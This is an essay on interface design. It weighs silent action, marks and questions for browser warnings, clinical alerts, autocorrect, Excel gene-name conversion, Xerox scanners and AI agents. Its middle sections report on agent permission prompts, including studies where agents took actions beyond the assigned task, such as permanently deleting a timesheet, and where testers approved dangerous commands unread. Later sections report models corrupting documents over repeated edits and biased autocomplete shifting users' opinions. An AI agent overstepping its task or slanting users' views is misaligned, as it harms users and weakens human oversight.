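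Akhawe and Felt thought that appearance explained only part of the 37-point gap between the browsers' SSL warnings, though Firefox's showed a picture of a policeman and used the word "untrusted". Chrome did not let people continue past the warning on certain important sites, such as PayPal, where they would probably have been careful, and this alone could account for up to 15 points. Firefox also remembered a person's decision, whereas Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Someone who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times therefore ignores one warning out of two in Firefox and nine out of ten in Chrome, despite behaving the same way in both.

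Better evidence that design matters came later, when Google gave Chrome a new SSL warning that made the safe choice stand out. The share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%.

Frequency seemed to matter as well. The most common error made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and people continued past 82% of those, about half the time within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of warnings, and people continued past 57% of those and took longer to decide. This fits with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because an expired certificate may also have surprised people when the site normally worked.

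Firefox and Chrome differed in how they handled a respectable page that tried to load a single dangerous element, such as an advertisement from a malicious site. Firefox silently blocked the element, while Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning. The share of people who continued past Chrome's malware warnings varied between 11% and 25% from week to week, while the Firefox figure hardly moved. Akhawe and Felt suspected that people did not believe Chrome's warnings about sites they trusted. If so, silent blocking protected people better here. Firefox's users lost an advertisement that few of them would have missed, and they did not have to choose between seeing the page and staying safe. It helped that the list of dangerous sites contained very few mistakes.

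### The social cost of disclosure

Disclosing that they used AI can also make others trust people less. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested how people judge someone who discloses using AI in their work. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks included communication, data analysis and art, and the people being judged included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

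Schilke and Reimann found that participants trusted people less when those people disclosed using AI. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann explain the loss mainly by legitimacy, roughly whether others see a way of working as proper.

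Research on journalism supports the general finding. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two earlier experiments in which readers found AI-written news less credible. The experiments measured reactions to a text more than to its author, so they are not a strict replication. The penalty may be temporary. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that disclosure may come to seem less suspicious as AI spreads and improves, but that this is still unclear.

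These experiments measured how an audience judges a person or a text, not whether users trust a tool less when it reports what it did. A faint underline that only the writer can see can't lower the recipient's trust. The findings matter more for marks that recipients can see, such as a label marking a paragraph as rewritten by AI. Writers have a reason to avoid tools that add such labels, or to remove the labels before sending. That may be bad for readers, who may be right to trust a text less when they learn how it was written.

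Participants in the experiments also reacted more harshly when a third party exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. This is an argument against silent corrections, because a writer who isn't told that a program rewrote a sentence can't disclose it, and someone else could still expose it.

### Designs that preserve attention

A mark in the text, such as a line under a corrected word, doesn't interrupt people, but they may not notice it. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which simulated phishing attacks fooled 90% of the people who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw an Internet Explorer warning that interrupted them, and none of those who saw a Firefox warning that interrupted them. Another study tracked the eyes of 16 people as they browsed normally, and none looked at the browser's lock icon.

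Those signals were easy to miss partly because they were away from what people were reading. Chrome put the specific SSL error in the main text of its warning, and people's behaviour differed by 24 points depending on the error. Firefox put it in a second window, and the error made little difference to what people did. Few people looked for further details, clicking "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings. A mark on the changed word would therefore probably work better than a toolbar icon or a link to an explanation, although these studies did not test marks on corrections. The mark should probably look the same each time, despite the results with polymorphic warnings, because writers need to recognise it at a glance.

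**Batched digests.** If nothing urgent depends on a notice, the program can save it for a daily or weekly summary. Van der Sijs and colleagues proposed a similar system for hospitals but did not test it. Once a day, a pharmacist or nurse would check low-urgency alerts, such as slowly rising laboratory values or a chance to switch a patient from a drip to tablets. The overnight recovery that Vance and colleagues measured gives some reason to think that people would read one daily summary more carefully than the same items scattered across the day. A summary would come too late for a misdirected message, because the recipient will already have opened it.

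The evidence is more encouraging for notices that are fewer and limited to cases that matter. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, compared with 10% to 20% for ordinary interaction alerts in the two meta-analyses. They accepted 60% in both the first year and the last, so there is no sign that they tired of the alerts.

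The details suggest that clinicians were using their judgement. They accepted only 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but 912 of 949 (96%) for the remaining patients. The comparison with other hospitals is rough, and there was no control group with less selective alerts. Still, these alerts gave clinicians specific information that they might well not have had. It is reasonable to expect the same of any notice, and an AI agent's requests for permission before every harmless command do not meet that standard.

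How selective a tool should be about showing notices depends on how much harm an error would do and how disruptive a notice would be. If the tool shows only some notices, users can no longer assume that nothing happened when they don't see one.

A designer can make a notice harder to dismiss. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines a system at Hokkaido University Hospital that requires physicians to enter a password to override an alert. The browser data give some reason to doubt that effort alone changes people's minds. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet more people continued in Chrome. Of the people who reached the last step of Firefox's three-click SSL warning, 85% completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggested that people make a single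 decision when they see a warning and that further clicks rarely change it. They did not design the study to test this, and a much greater obstacle might still work.

Asking for a reason has a similar weakness, because people can give a stock answer as automatically as they click a button. The request might make a physician think again, and the answer leaves a record for others, but O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common answers such as "Will monitor" explained little.

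Friction seems more promising when it directs people to the possible error. Some experimental systems for radiologists ask for the radiologist's own reading of an image before showing the AI's, and studies suggest that such designs can reduce misplaced reliance with an acceptable loss of performance. The email program could similarly ask the sender to type the recipient's surname when a message contains medical records and the address is new. The sender would probably notice if a message meant for Dr Patel was addressed to Dr Patterson, but might not notice if it was addressed to the wrong Dr Patel. If the program also asked for the surname on routine messages such as lunch invitations, people would soon copy it from the address line without reading it.

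## How can a designer choose between silence, a mark and a question?

Designers mostly judge by feel whether an error would do enough harm to justify a disruption. With decision theory, they can calculate the answer by listing the possible outcomes, putting a value on each and weighting the values by probability. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) shows how to use this method to decide when office software should act without being told to. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can take the next step.

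### A threshold for acting

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, tried the idea in LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was high enough, LookOut looked for a date and time in the text and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could edit and save. If it couldn't find a specific time, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month.

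There are four possible outcomes, because the program either acts or does nothing, and the user either wants the help or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Let p now be the probability that the user wants the help. Acting has an average utility of 1.0 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p), and doing nothing has 0.6 × p + 1.0 × (1 − p). Acting therefore gains 0.4 when the user wants help and loses 0.6 when the user doesn't. The options are equal when 0.4 × p = 0.6 × (1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. More generally, if B is the benefit of wanted help and L is the loss from unwanted help:

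threshold = L ÷ (L + B)

Above the threshold, acting is better than doing nothing. The threshold depends on the user's situation. An unwanted window is worse for someone deep in another task, and if that lowered its utility from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold would rise to 0.67. A user in a hurry loses more when LookOut fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

LookOut could also ask. A question slightly annoys users who want help, but it bothers users who don't want help less than an unwanted action would. If asking has a utility of 0.9 for users who want an appointment and 0.8 for users who don't, LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.4, ask when p is between 0.4 and 0.8, and act when p is above 0.8. Users could adjust the utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

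Horvitz does not report whether LookOut helped people schedule meetings faster or with fewer mistakes, so the case for the framework depends on its reasoning. The framework also covers only the decision to act. LookOut's designer did not have to decide whether to tell the user, because the result appeared in a window on the screen. A keyboard or an agent can act without showing anything, so its designer has to decide separately whether to make the action visible.

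### When a mark beats silence

The same method can cover that choice. The extension here is only an illustration, and its numbers are guesses that show how the answer moves. Suppose a program is going to make a change and the designer has to decide whether to mark it. All costs are in seconds of the user's time:

- p is the chance that the user wants the change.
- H is the harm from a wrong change that the user doesn't catch.
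- r is the cost of repairing a wrong change that the user does catch.
- d0 and d1 are the chances of catching a wrong change without a mark and with one.
- c is the attention that each mark costs, whether or not the change was right.

A silent change costs nothing if it is right. If it is wrong, the user either catches it and pays r, or misses it and pays H. The average costs are:

silent = (1 − p) × [d0 × r + (1 − d0) × H]

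marked = c + (1 − p) × [d1 × r + (1 − d1) × H]

Subtracting one from the other shows that marking is better when:

(1 − p) × (d1 − d0) × (H − r) > c

The left side multiplies how often the change is wrong, how many more of the wrong changes people catch because of the mark, and how much each catch saves.

| | Keyboard correction | Search-box correction |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| d0 and d1 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.8 |
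| H and r | 30 and 2 seconds | 3 and 1 seconds |
| Benefit of a mark | 0.224 seconds | 0.016 seconds |
| Cost of a mark (c) | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Better choice | Mark | Stay silent |

The keyboard should mark its corrections, but the benefit is small, about two minutes saved per 1,000 corrections. Silence would be better if the keyboard were right more than 99.1% of the time, or if writers ignored the mark so often that they caught fewer than 58% of the wrong changes.

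The 30 seconds is also an average over very different errors. If a wrong surname in a letter to a client wastes an hour, a mark on that word is worth almost 29 seconds at the same accuracy. So a keyboard could reasonably mark changed names more prominently than changed common words.

When results in the search box look irrelevant, the user types the query again, so a mark saves little time. But someone searching for a rare surname might read about the wrong family for several minutes. A mark is worth showing once catching an error saves more than 12.5 seconds.

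### Irreversible actions and unread approvals

Suppose instead that an agent is about to delete a file permanently. Nobody can repair a wrong deletion, so r equals H, and H − r is zero. By this measure, a notice afterwards isn't worth any attention. This slightly understates its value, because an owner who learns of the loss on Monday has more time to redo the work than one who learns of it on Friday.

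A question comes early enough to help, provided that somebody reads it. Let q be the cost of answering and a the share of wrong requests that people approve unread. Asking is better than deleting silently when:

q < (1 − p) × (1 − a) × H

If p = 0.99, H = 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours of lost work) and q = 5 seconds, the right side is 100 × (1 − a) seconds. When people read every request (a = 0), the question saves 100 seconds on average, 20 times the 5 seconds it takes. When a is above 0.95, the question takes more time than it saves.

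*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common rule of thumb that irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending emails, "always warrant approval". The formula supports this rule only if enough people read the approval requests, and some evidence suggests that they may not.

In a study commissioned by the AI developer Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That puts *a* at about 0.86, so the question about the file would still be worth asking, because it would save 13.6 seconds and take 5. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, when the question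 would save only about as much time as it takes. Anthropic, however, was making a case for replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so people protecting their own files might do better.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much lower figure among people outside the software industry. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Among the 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action, 12 (35.3%) allowed the agent to permanently delete an old work timesheet. With a at 0.35, the question would save about 65 seconds. These participants saw few prompts, all in plain language, which may be why they rejected more.

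Some of the people who approved actions outside the task probably read the requests and agreed with them. The group approved 40.3% of requests across all seven actions, but 88.2% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Approving an action outside the task is therefore weak evidence that someone didn't read the request.

The overall approval rate is an even worse guide to a, because many approvals are correct, as many physicians' overrides are. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they do say no to some kinds of question.

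Designers can influence a. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt told the user too little. Such prompts often show a command without its effect on files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners consider whether they could undo an action when deciding on permissions, and suggests that prompts should show this. A prompt such as "Delete 214 photos permanently (no backup)" gives people a better reason to stop than a line of code does.

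### Undo instead of warnings

The formula treats the effort of repair as fixed, but a designer can often reduce it. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the tool should delete the file without asking when a is high, even though the formula seems to favor this.

In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* (List Apart, 2007), the interface designer Aza Raskin argued that people learn to close a document and click "Okay" as a single gesture, so they click before thinking about the question. A louder warning only makes them want to get rid of it faster. Raskin thought that harder confirmations fail too. The game *Guild Wars* made players type a character's name before deleting it, but this draws attention to the typing and away from the decision. He preferred Gmail's approach, which deleted a message at once, offered a link to undo the deletion, and kept the message in the trash in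 case the user missed the link.

Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, more bluntly called confirmation boxes "completely ineffective" and said he had never seen anyone click "No". Both articles argue from experience and report no experiments. Platt's claim is too strong, since Yan's participants rejected most of the actions that went beyond the task. But after 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers came close to the behavior he described.

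The formulas give a rough idea of how much undo could help. Suppose the agent moves the file to a trash folder instead of deleting it, and restoring it takes 20 seconds. Without a notice, there is a 50% chance that the owner realises in time that a needed file is missing. A one-line notice that takes a second to read raises this to 90%. These numbers are also invented, except for the two lower values of *a*, which come from Yan and Anthropic.

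| What the agent does | Average cost per deletion |
|---|---|
| Deletes permanently without asking | 100 seconds |
| Asks first, with a = 0.95 | 100 seconds |
| Asks first, with a = 0.86 | 91 seconds |
| Asks first, with a = 0.35 | 40 seconds |
| Moves the file to the trash silently | 50 seconds |
| Moves the file to the trash and says so | 11 seconds |

Asking before a permanent deletion would beat the trash folder with a notice only if people approved fewer than about 6% of the wrong requests. Much of the trash folder's benefit comes from the notice, which saves about 39 seconds because the owner can still undo the deletion. The same notice would save nothing after a permanent deletion. Being able to undo an action is therefore a reason to tell people more about it, although designers may be tempted to tell them less.

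Claude Code already relies on reversibility in a similar way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in auto mode the agent may edit files inside a project without a check, because the programmer can review the edits later in version control. Shell commands and changes outside the project go through an automatic check unless a rule already allows them. But the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the state of the files. Discarded edits are easy to recover if the programmer had saved them to version control and may be impossible to recover otherwise, so Anthropic later gave the checker information about whether edits had been saved.

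Undo has limits, as some of Raskin's readers pointed out in the comments. In a shared document, someone else may already have typed where the deleted paragraph used to be. A program can make email reversible by holding each message for a while, but people who need a message to arrive at once will dislike the delay. Keeping deleted data can also defeat the purpose of deleting it for privacy.

Platt later proposed in MSDN Magazine (2018) that the program require a second person's approval for an expensive and dangerous operation that nobody can undo. If two people each approve 86% of wrong requests independently, together they stop about 25%, compared with 14% for one person. For the file, requiring both approvals would save about 25 seconds but take 10 seconds of answering, plus the wait. The gain would shrink if each person assumed that the other had checked.

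### Questions during a long task

Horvitz's framework deals with one decision at a time, but an agent may take 30 steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If each step is 90% reliable, the agent gets through ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to put checks in such a task. Their model uses the reliability of each step and the time it takes a person to check the result, find an error and wait for the agent to redo the work. It works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimise the total time. In one five-step example, where the first two steps are 70% reliable and the others 85% to 90%, it places checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

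They tested the model with 48 participants who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. The average task took 265 seconds with a single check at the end and 229 seconds with checks at the calculated points, which 81% of participants preferred. Most of the gain came from tasks with early errors, where the extra checks cut the time by about 29%, but they made tasks with late errors 4.5% longer.

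The model assumes that a person who checks always recognises a wrong result, as if *a* were zero. In the researchers' preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 runs. The model also counts only time, so it gives a wrong payment no more weight than any other step that takes as long to redo.

Questions also differ in how much attention they take. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures the effort an agent's questions take by counting one point for each question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. For example, it is worth asking customers whether they would accept a particular replacement, because only they know, but not worth asking them to confirm their only order. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges picked the one with the higher score as taking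 more effort 75% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then allowed eight language models only one to three questions per customer-service task. This reduced the demand on customers' attention by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of the score they had earned with unlimited questions. Another model played the customers, so the reduction is an estimate of what real people would experience. The results still suggest that many of agents' questions are avoidable, and cutting those would lower q and might also lower a.

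### The 2019 guidelines

Many designers work from guidelines instead of formulas. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a Microsoft team that included Horvitz, condensed 168 recommendations from research and industry into 18 rules. Several correspond closely to quantities in the formulas:

| Guideline | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Time services based on context | Lowers c and q |
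| Support efficient dismissal | Lowers the cost of unwanted help |
| Support efficient correction | Lowers r |
| Scope services when in doubt | Makes the system ask, or do less, when p is low |
| Make clear why the system did what it did | May raise d1 |
| Provide global controls | Lets users choose how the system behaves |

No rule calls for a notice of each intervention. "Notify users about changes" covers new or updated capabilities, so it is closer to a policy disclosure.

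The team tested the guidelines in stages. Eleven of its members tried an early list of 20 on 13 products and cut it to 18. Then 49 design practitioners each looked for examples in one of 20 popular products, such as email filters, navigation apps and phone keyboards. They found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. The guideline on explanations was among the most often broken. Finally, 11 experts compared the old and new wording of nine guidelines.

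These tests show that practitioners can understand the guidelines and recognise them in real products, but not that people make fewer mistakes with products that follow them. The method also suits silent interventions poorly, because an evaluator inspecting a screen can't see a post that a filter has removed. No one reported an example of "Scope services when in doubt" in either social network, and one participant said the guideline was hard to assess without knowing what happens behind the scenes.

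Amershi and colleagues deliberately left Horvitz's principle of weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties out of their guidelines, because that weighing happens inside the model and not in the interface. This made the guidelines easier to check. They include making corrections easy, but they don't help a designer decide whether a particular correction deserves a mark.

### What the formulas leave out

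The formulas treat each mark separately, but adding marks can make people notice each one less. Suppose a keyboard starts marking trivial changes such as added spaces, and habituation lowers the share of wrong words that writers catch from 80% to 55%. Marking the wrong words is then no longer worthwhile, even though each new mark seemed to take only a tenth of a second. A designer could limit the total number of marks, as Zhang and colleagues did for questions, or time them better. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) weighs the harm of delaying an alert against the harm of interrupting someone now, which would suit a notice that is still useful an hour later.

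The numbers also depend on who supplies them. H and c measure the user's time, but the operator decides whether to show the mark. A wrong change that nobody notices may do the operator no harm, while a visible one can bring complaints. The operator may therefore prefer silence even when users would be better off with a notice.

The harm can also fall on someone other than the user. If a program sends medical records to the wrong address, the patient loses their privacy, while the sender only spends a few minutes apologising. A designer could add the patient's loss to H, but the patient never sees the mark and can't answer the question, so their protection depends on how carefully the sender reads. Adding everything up also means that a large enough benefit to the user could justify any intrusion on someone else. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses a similar calculation to choose between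 staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, but it does not let a large benefit offset missing authorisation. An agent that could save its user an hour by reading a colleague's private messages would still need permission to read them.

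## When should software correct text and data without asking?

Software corrects text and data far more often than it refuses requests or deletes files, and users don't need to be told about most of its corrections. The marking formula favours silence when a correction is nearly always right. But accuracy alone is a poor guide, because some of the most widespread silent errors came from software that was right almost every time. Those errors continued for years because the wrong results looked plausible and the software had not kept the originals.

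### How a keyboard chooses a word

Keyboards differ in their details, but the usual method weighs how common each candidate word is against how likely a slip is to turn it into the letters on the screen. For a typed string t and a candidate word w:

P(w given t) is proportional to P(w) × P(t given w)

A language model supplies the first factor, often using the preceding words. A model of typing errors supplies the second, which is possible because people hit neighbouring keys and swap letters in predictable ways. If one candidate scores higher than the typed string by a wide enough margin, the keyboard replaces the string with it.

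Suppose someone types "thier". If "their" makes up 2,500 of every million words, and people swap the e and i once in 500 times, they will type "thier" by mistake five times per million words. Thier is also a surname, which might come up 0.1 times per million words. The odds are 50 to 1 that the person meant "their", so changing it is right 98% of the time.

If a solicitor has a client called Thier and writes the name 50 times per million words, the odds of a typo are 5 to 50, and the same correction is wrong 91% of the time. The keyboard's overall accuracy hardly changes, because few people know anyone called Thier. A capital letter helps to identify the name, except at the start of a sentence, but people often leave it out on a phone.

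Software is most likely to wrongly correct names, dialect words and specialist terms, because they are rare in the text that language models learn from but common in some people's writing. Someone who writes "didnae" in Scots, or a pharmacist who types the name of a new drug, may have to undo the same correction every day, while most users never see it. If the word is missing from the keyboard's vocabulary, even careful typing may not prevent the correction.

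A keyboard can learn from the words a person restores after a correction. But a writer who doesn't notice a correction won't restore the original word, so correcting words silently also deprives the keyboard of evidence it needs to improve.

Apple (2023) gave the iPhone's autocorrect a new language model and, in the same update, began to underline corrected words temporarily and let people revert them with a tap. Until then, autocorrect had mostly changed words silently. MacRumors' *iOS 17* describes a blue line that shows the original word and any other likely corrections when tapped. Being able to revert a word with a tap matters as much as seeing the line, since the original stays available and the repair takes about a second. Because the line is temporary, it helps writers who check a message before sending it, but not those who reread it the next day.

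### Genes that turned into dates

Spreadsheets also change entries automatically, based on what users probably mean. Biologists named one human gene SEPT2, after proteins called septins, and another MARCH1. When Microsoft Excel opens a list that contains these names, it changes them to 2-Sep and 1-Mar. A date is a sensible interpretation for most spreadsheet users, but almost never for geneticists.

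*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016) measured how often such errors reached print. Ziemann and colleagues used a program to screen 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained errors. The share was above 20% in *Nature* and *Nature Genetics*, so review at selective journals evidently did not catch the problem. More influential journals tended to have more affected papers, possibly because those papers come with larger data sets.

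Because the 2016 paper attracted a lot of attention, Abeysooriya and colleagues expected the errors to become rarer. Instead, in *Gene name errors* (2021), they found no substantial change between 2014 and 2020, and 30.9% of papers with Excel gene lists were affected. That figure is not directly comparable with 19.6%, because they sampled a much wider range of journals and also counted genes that had turned into five-digit numbers, which made up about 15% of the errors. Excel stores a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, so SEPT2 can become 2 September 2020 and then 44076 if someone reformats the column.

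Some of the damage is permanent. *Gene Updater* presents a tool for restoring gene names that were converted to dates. In a test on files published in June 2022, 28 of the 81 files with gene names had date errors, and the tool could repair 22 of those 28. The other six contained entries such as Mar-01, which could stand for either MARC1 or MARCH1, with no further description to show which gene it was.

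When Excel converts a gene name to a date such as 2-Sep, most scientists never see the error, though few would accept it if they did. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and about 27 had names that Excel was likely to convert, so someone who checks 50 random rows of a complete list has only about a 6.5% chance of seeing one. Sorting the column would work much better, because Excel puts dates and numbers before text, but people won't think to do it unless they already suspect the problem.

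In the end, the committee that names human genes published new guidelines in 2020 that changed SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1. The new names protect new lists, but older data sets still contain the old ones. In 2023 Microsoft added a setting that stops Excel from turning letters and numbers into dates. The conversion stays on unless the user switches it off, so the setting mainly helps people who already know about the problem.

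Excel can now also prompt users to choose whether to keep the conversions when they open a plain text data file. This seems the better remedy because it takes only one prompt per file, however many genes the file contains, and the prompt appears before saving makes the change permanent.

### The scanners that changed numbers

A person who scans a page doesn't expect the machine to edit it, but some Xerox machines did, as Kriesel describes in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. In July 2013 he and his colleagues scanned a construction plan and noticed that a large room was labeled with a smaller area than the little room next door. In one case, according to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, 21.11 had become 14.13. One machine made the same errors on every scan, while another produced different wrong numbers each time.

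Image compression caused the errors. Kriesel had turned off text recognition, which also often misreads digits. To make files smaller, the machines cut each page into small patches, grouped patches that looked alike, and stored only one patch from each group, which they used in place of the others. If the software grouped a small 6 with an 8 and stored the 8, the scan showed a clean 8 where the 6 had been. A safer version of the method also stores the differences between each patch and its substitute, so the exact original can be restored.

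Xerox had technically disclosed the risk. Its manual of about 300 pages contained two notices, and the administrator's panel showed another for the compression setting called "normal", but only when someone changed the setting. Kriesel reports that Xerox's support staff did not know the machines could substitute characters.

Xerox's disclosure was also wrong, because it first told customers that the factory setting, a higher quality level, was safe. Kriesel then reproduced the errors at that level, and Xerox confirmed that a software bug had affected all the compression modes for eight years. Customers who had read every warning and followed Xerox's advice could still have produced false documents. Xerox began releasing patches on 22 August 2013. Hundreds of thousands of machines needed them, but Xerox had no central list of customers because it sold through many separate dealers.

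### Why plausible errors escape checking

When a bad photocopy blurs a 6, the reader can see that the digit needs checking. The Xerox machines replaced the unclear digit with a sharp one from elsewhere on the page, which removed both the correct number and the sign that it was uncertain. Chalmers and MacColl had criticised their own museum map for a milder version of this problem, because it showed a visitor's uncertain position as a precise point.

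Readers can spot a sharp but wrong number only if it conflicts with something else they know. In the construction plan, the wrong number conflicted with the room sizes. Kriesel found another error, a 65 that had become an 85, because the numbers in that column normally rose from top to bottom. A drug dose or an item on an invoice may leave readers with nothing to compare it with, in which case reading it more carefully won't help.

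Comparing the scan with the original would help, but offices often scan documents so they can throw the paper away. Kriesel points out that where the software had reused a patch, nobody could prove afterwards which character had been on the page.

Some data includes information that can be used to detect errors. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so changing any single digit makes the number invalid. An invoice total can also reveal a changed amount, if someone adds up the column. Software that transforms important data could run these checks automatically and interrupt the user only when one fails. This would take far less of the user's attention than a notice about every transformation, but it would not protect numbers that have no such check.

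### What language models change when they rewrite

A spelling corrector changes only one word, but a language model asked to reorganise a document often rewrites the whole thing, so it may alter any part. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage this does over a long series of edits.

They used real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, each a few thousand words long at most. Every edit was paired with another that reversed it. For example, a model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document. Each simulation ran ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and a program written for each field compared the result with the original. For recipes, it checked ingredients,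 quantities, steps and tips, and ignored harmless differences such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g.

The table shows four of the 19 models. A score of 100 means nothing was lost, and a severe failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
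| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The first three were the strongest models in the study, and they lost about 25% on average. Severe failures accounted for about 80% of the damage, so the loss was not an even 1.4% or so per edit. Most round trips went well, and then one ruined a large part of the document. A user who tries a model on two or three edits will therefore probably see good results and conclude too early that it is safe to stop checking.

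The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. Deletions are easy to catch, because a program can count the entries in a set of accounts before and after an edit, but this won't catch an entry with the wrong amount. As models improve, they will probably make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may more often be plausible mistakes, like the sharp but incorrect 8 in the Xerox case, than missing content.

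The test was hard in some respects, because the models had to restructure whole documents, nobody checked the work between steps, and each model also received files on the same topic that it did not need for the edits. GPT 5.4's final score was 71.5 with those files and 77.8 without them. Document length mattered more, with GPT 5.4 scoring 91.4 on the shortest documents and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Python code was the only field where most models did almost no damage. Fixing the spelling in a short letter should be much less risky than these averages suggest.

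The scores also date from spring 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the table. GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 were only 16 months apart, so current models may well do much better. The study is still good evidence of how the damage occurs, but its scores are a poor guide to how much damage today's users should expect.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Writing assistants can also influence what people think. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these participants were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. Jakesch and colleagues did not think they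 had harmed anyone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), they called the shift "likely transient" and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who received suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so new arguments alone did not explain the shift. It also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested text.

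The second experiment tested whether telling people about the bias reduced its effect. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, and weeks later had them write with a biased assistant. They told some participants about the bias before they started and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion. Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. According to *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers had registered both experiments in advance, which makes it less likely that they selected a chance result.

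Each of these suggestions appeared on the screen, and nothing entered the essay unless the writer pressed a key. But the writers could not see the slant, and marking each suggestion would not have revealed it, because it lay in the pattern across many suggestions rather than in any single one. The warning was closer to a policy disclosure, since people learned from it that the assistant was biased but had to work out for themselves how each phrase might be affecting them.

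Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need to see a message alongside the biased suggestions as they appear. That is worth testing, but reducing the slant would be more direct. The experiments used deliberately biased assistants and measured opinions only over a short period, so they don't show how far ordinary products shift opinions, or for how long. They do suggest that disclosing the slant would not make a slanted assistant harmless.

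Readers may also form a different view of the writer. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion as a systematic difference in how other people perceive writers and their opinions when the writers use AI. Writers can approve every changed word and still be unable to judge this effect, because it depends on how other people perceive the whole text.

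### Does it help to know how the assistant works?

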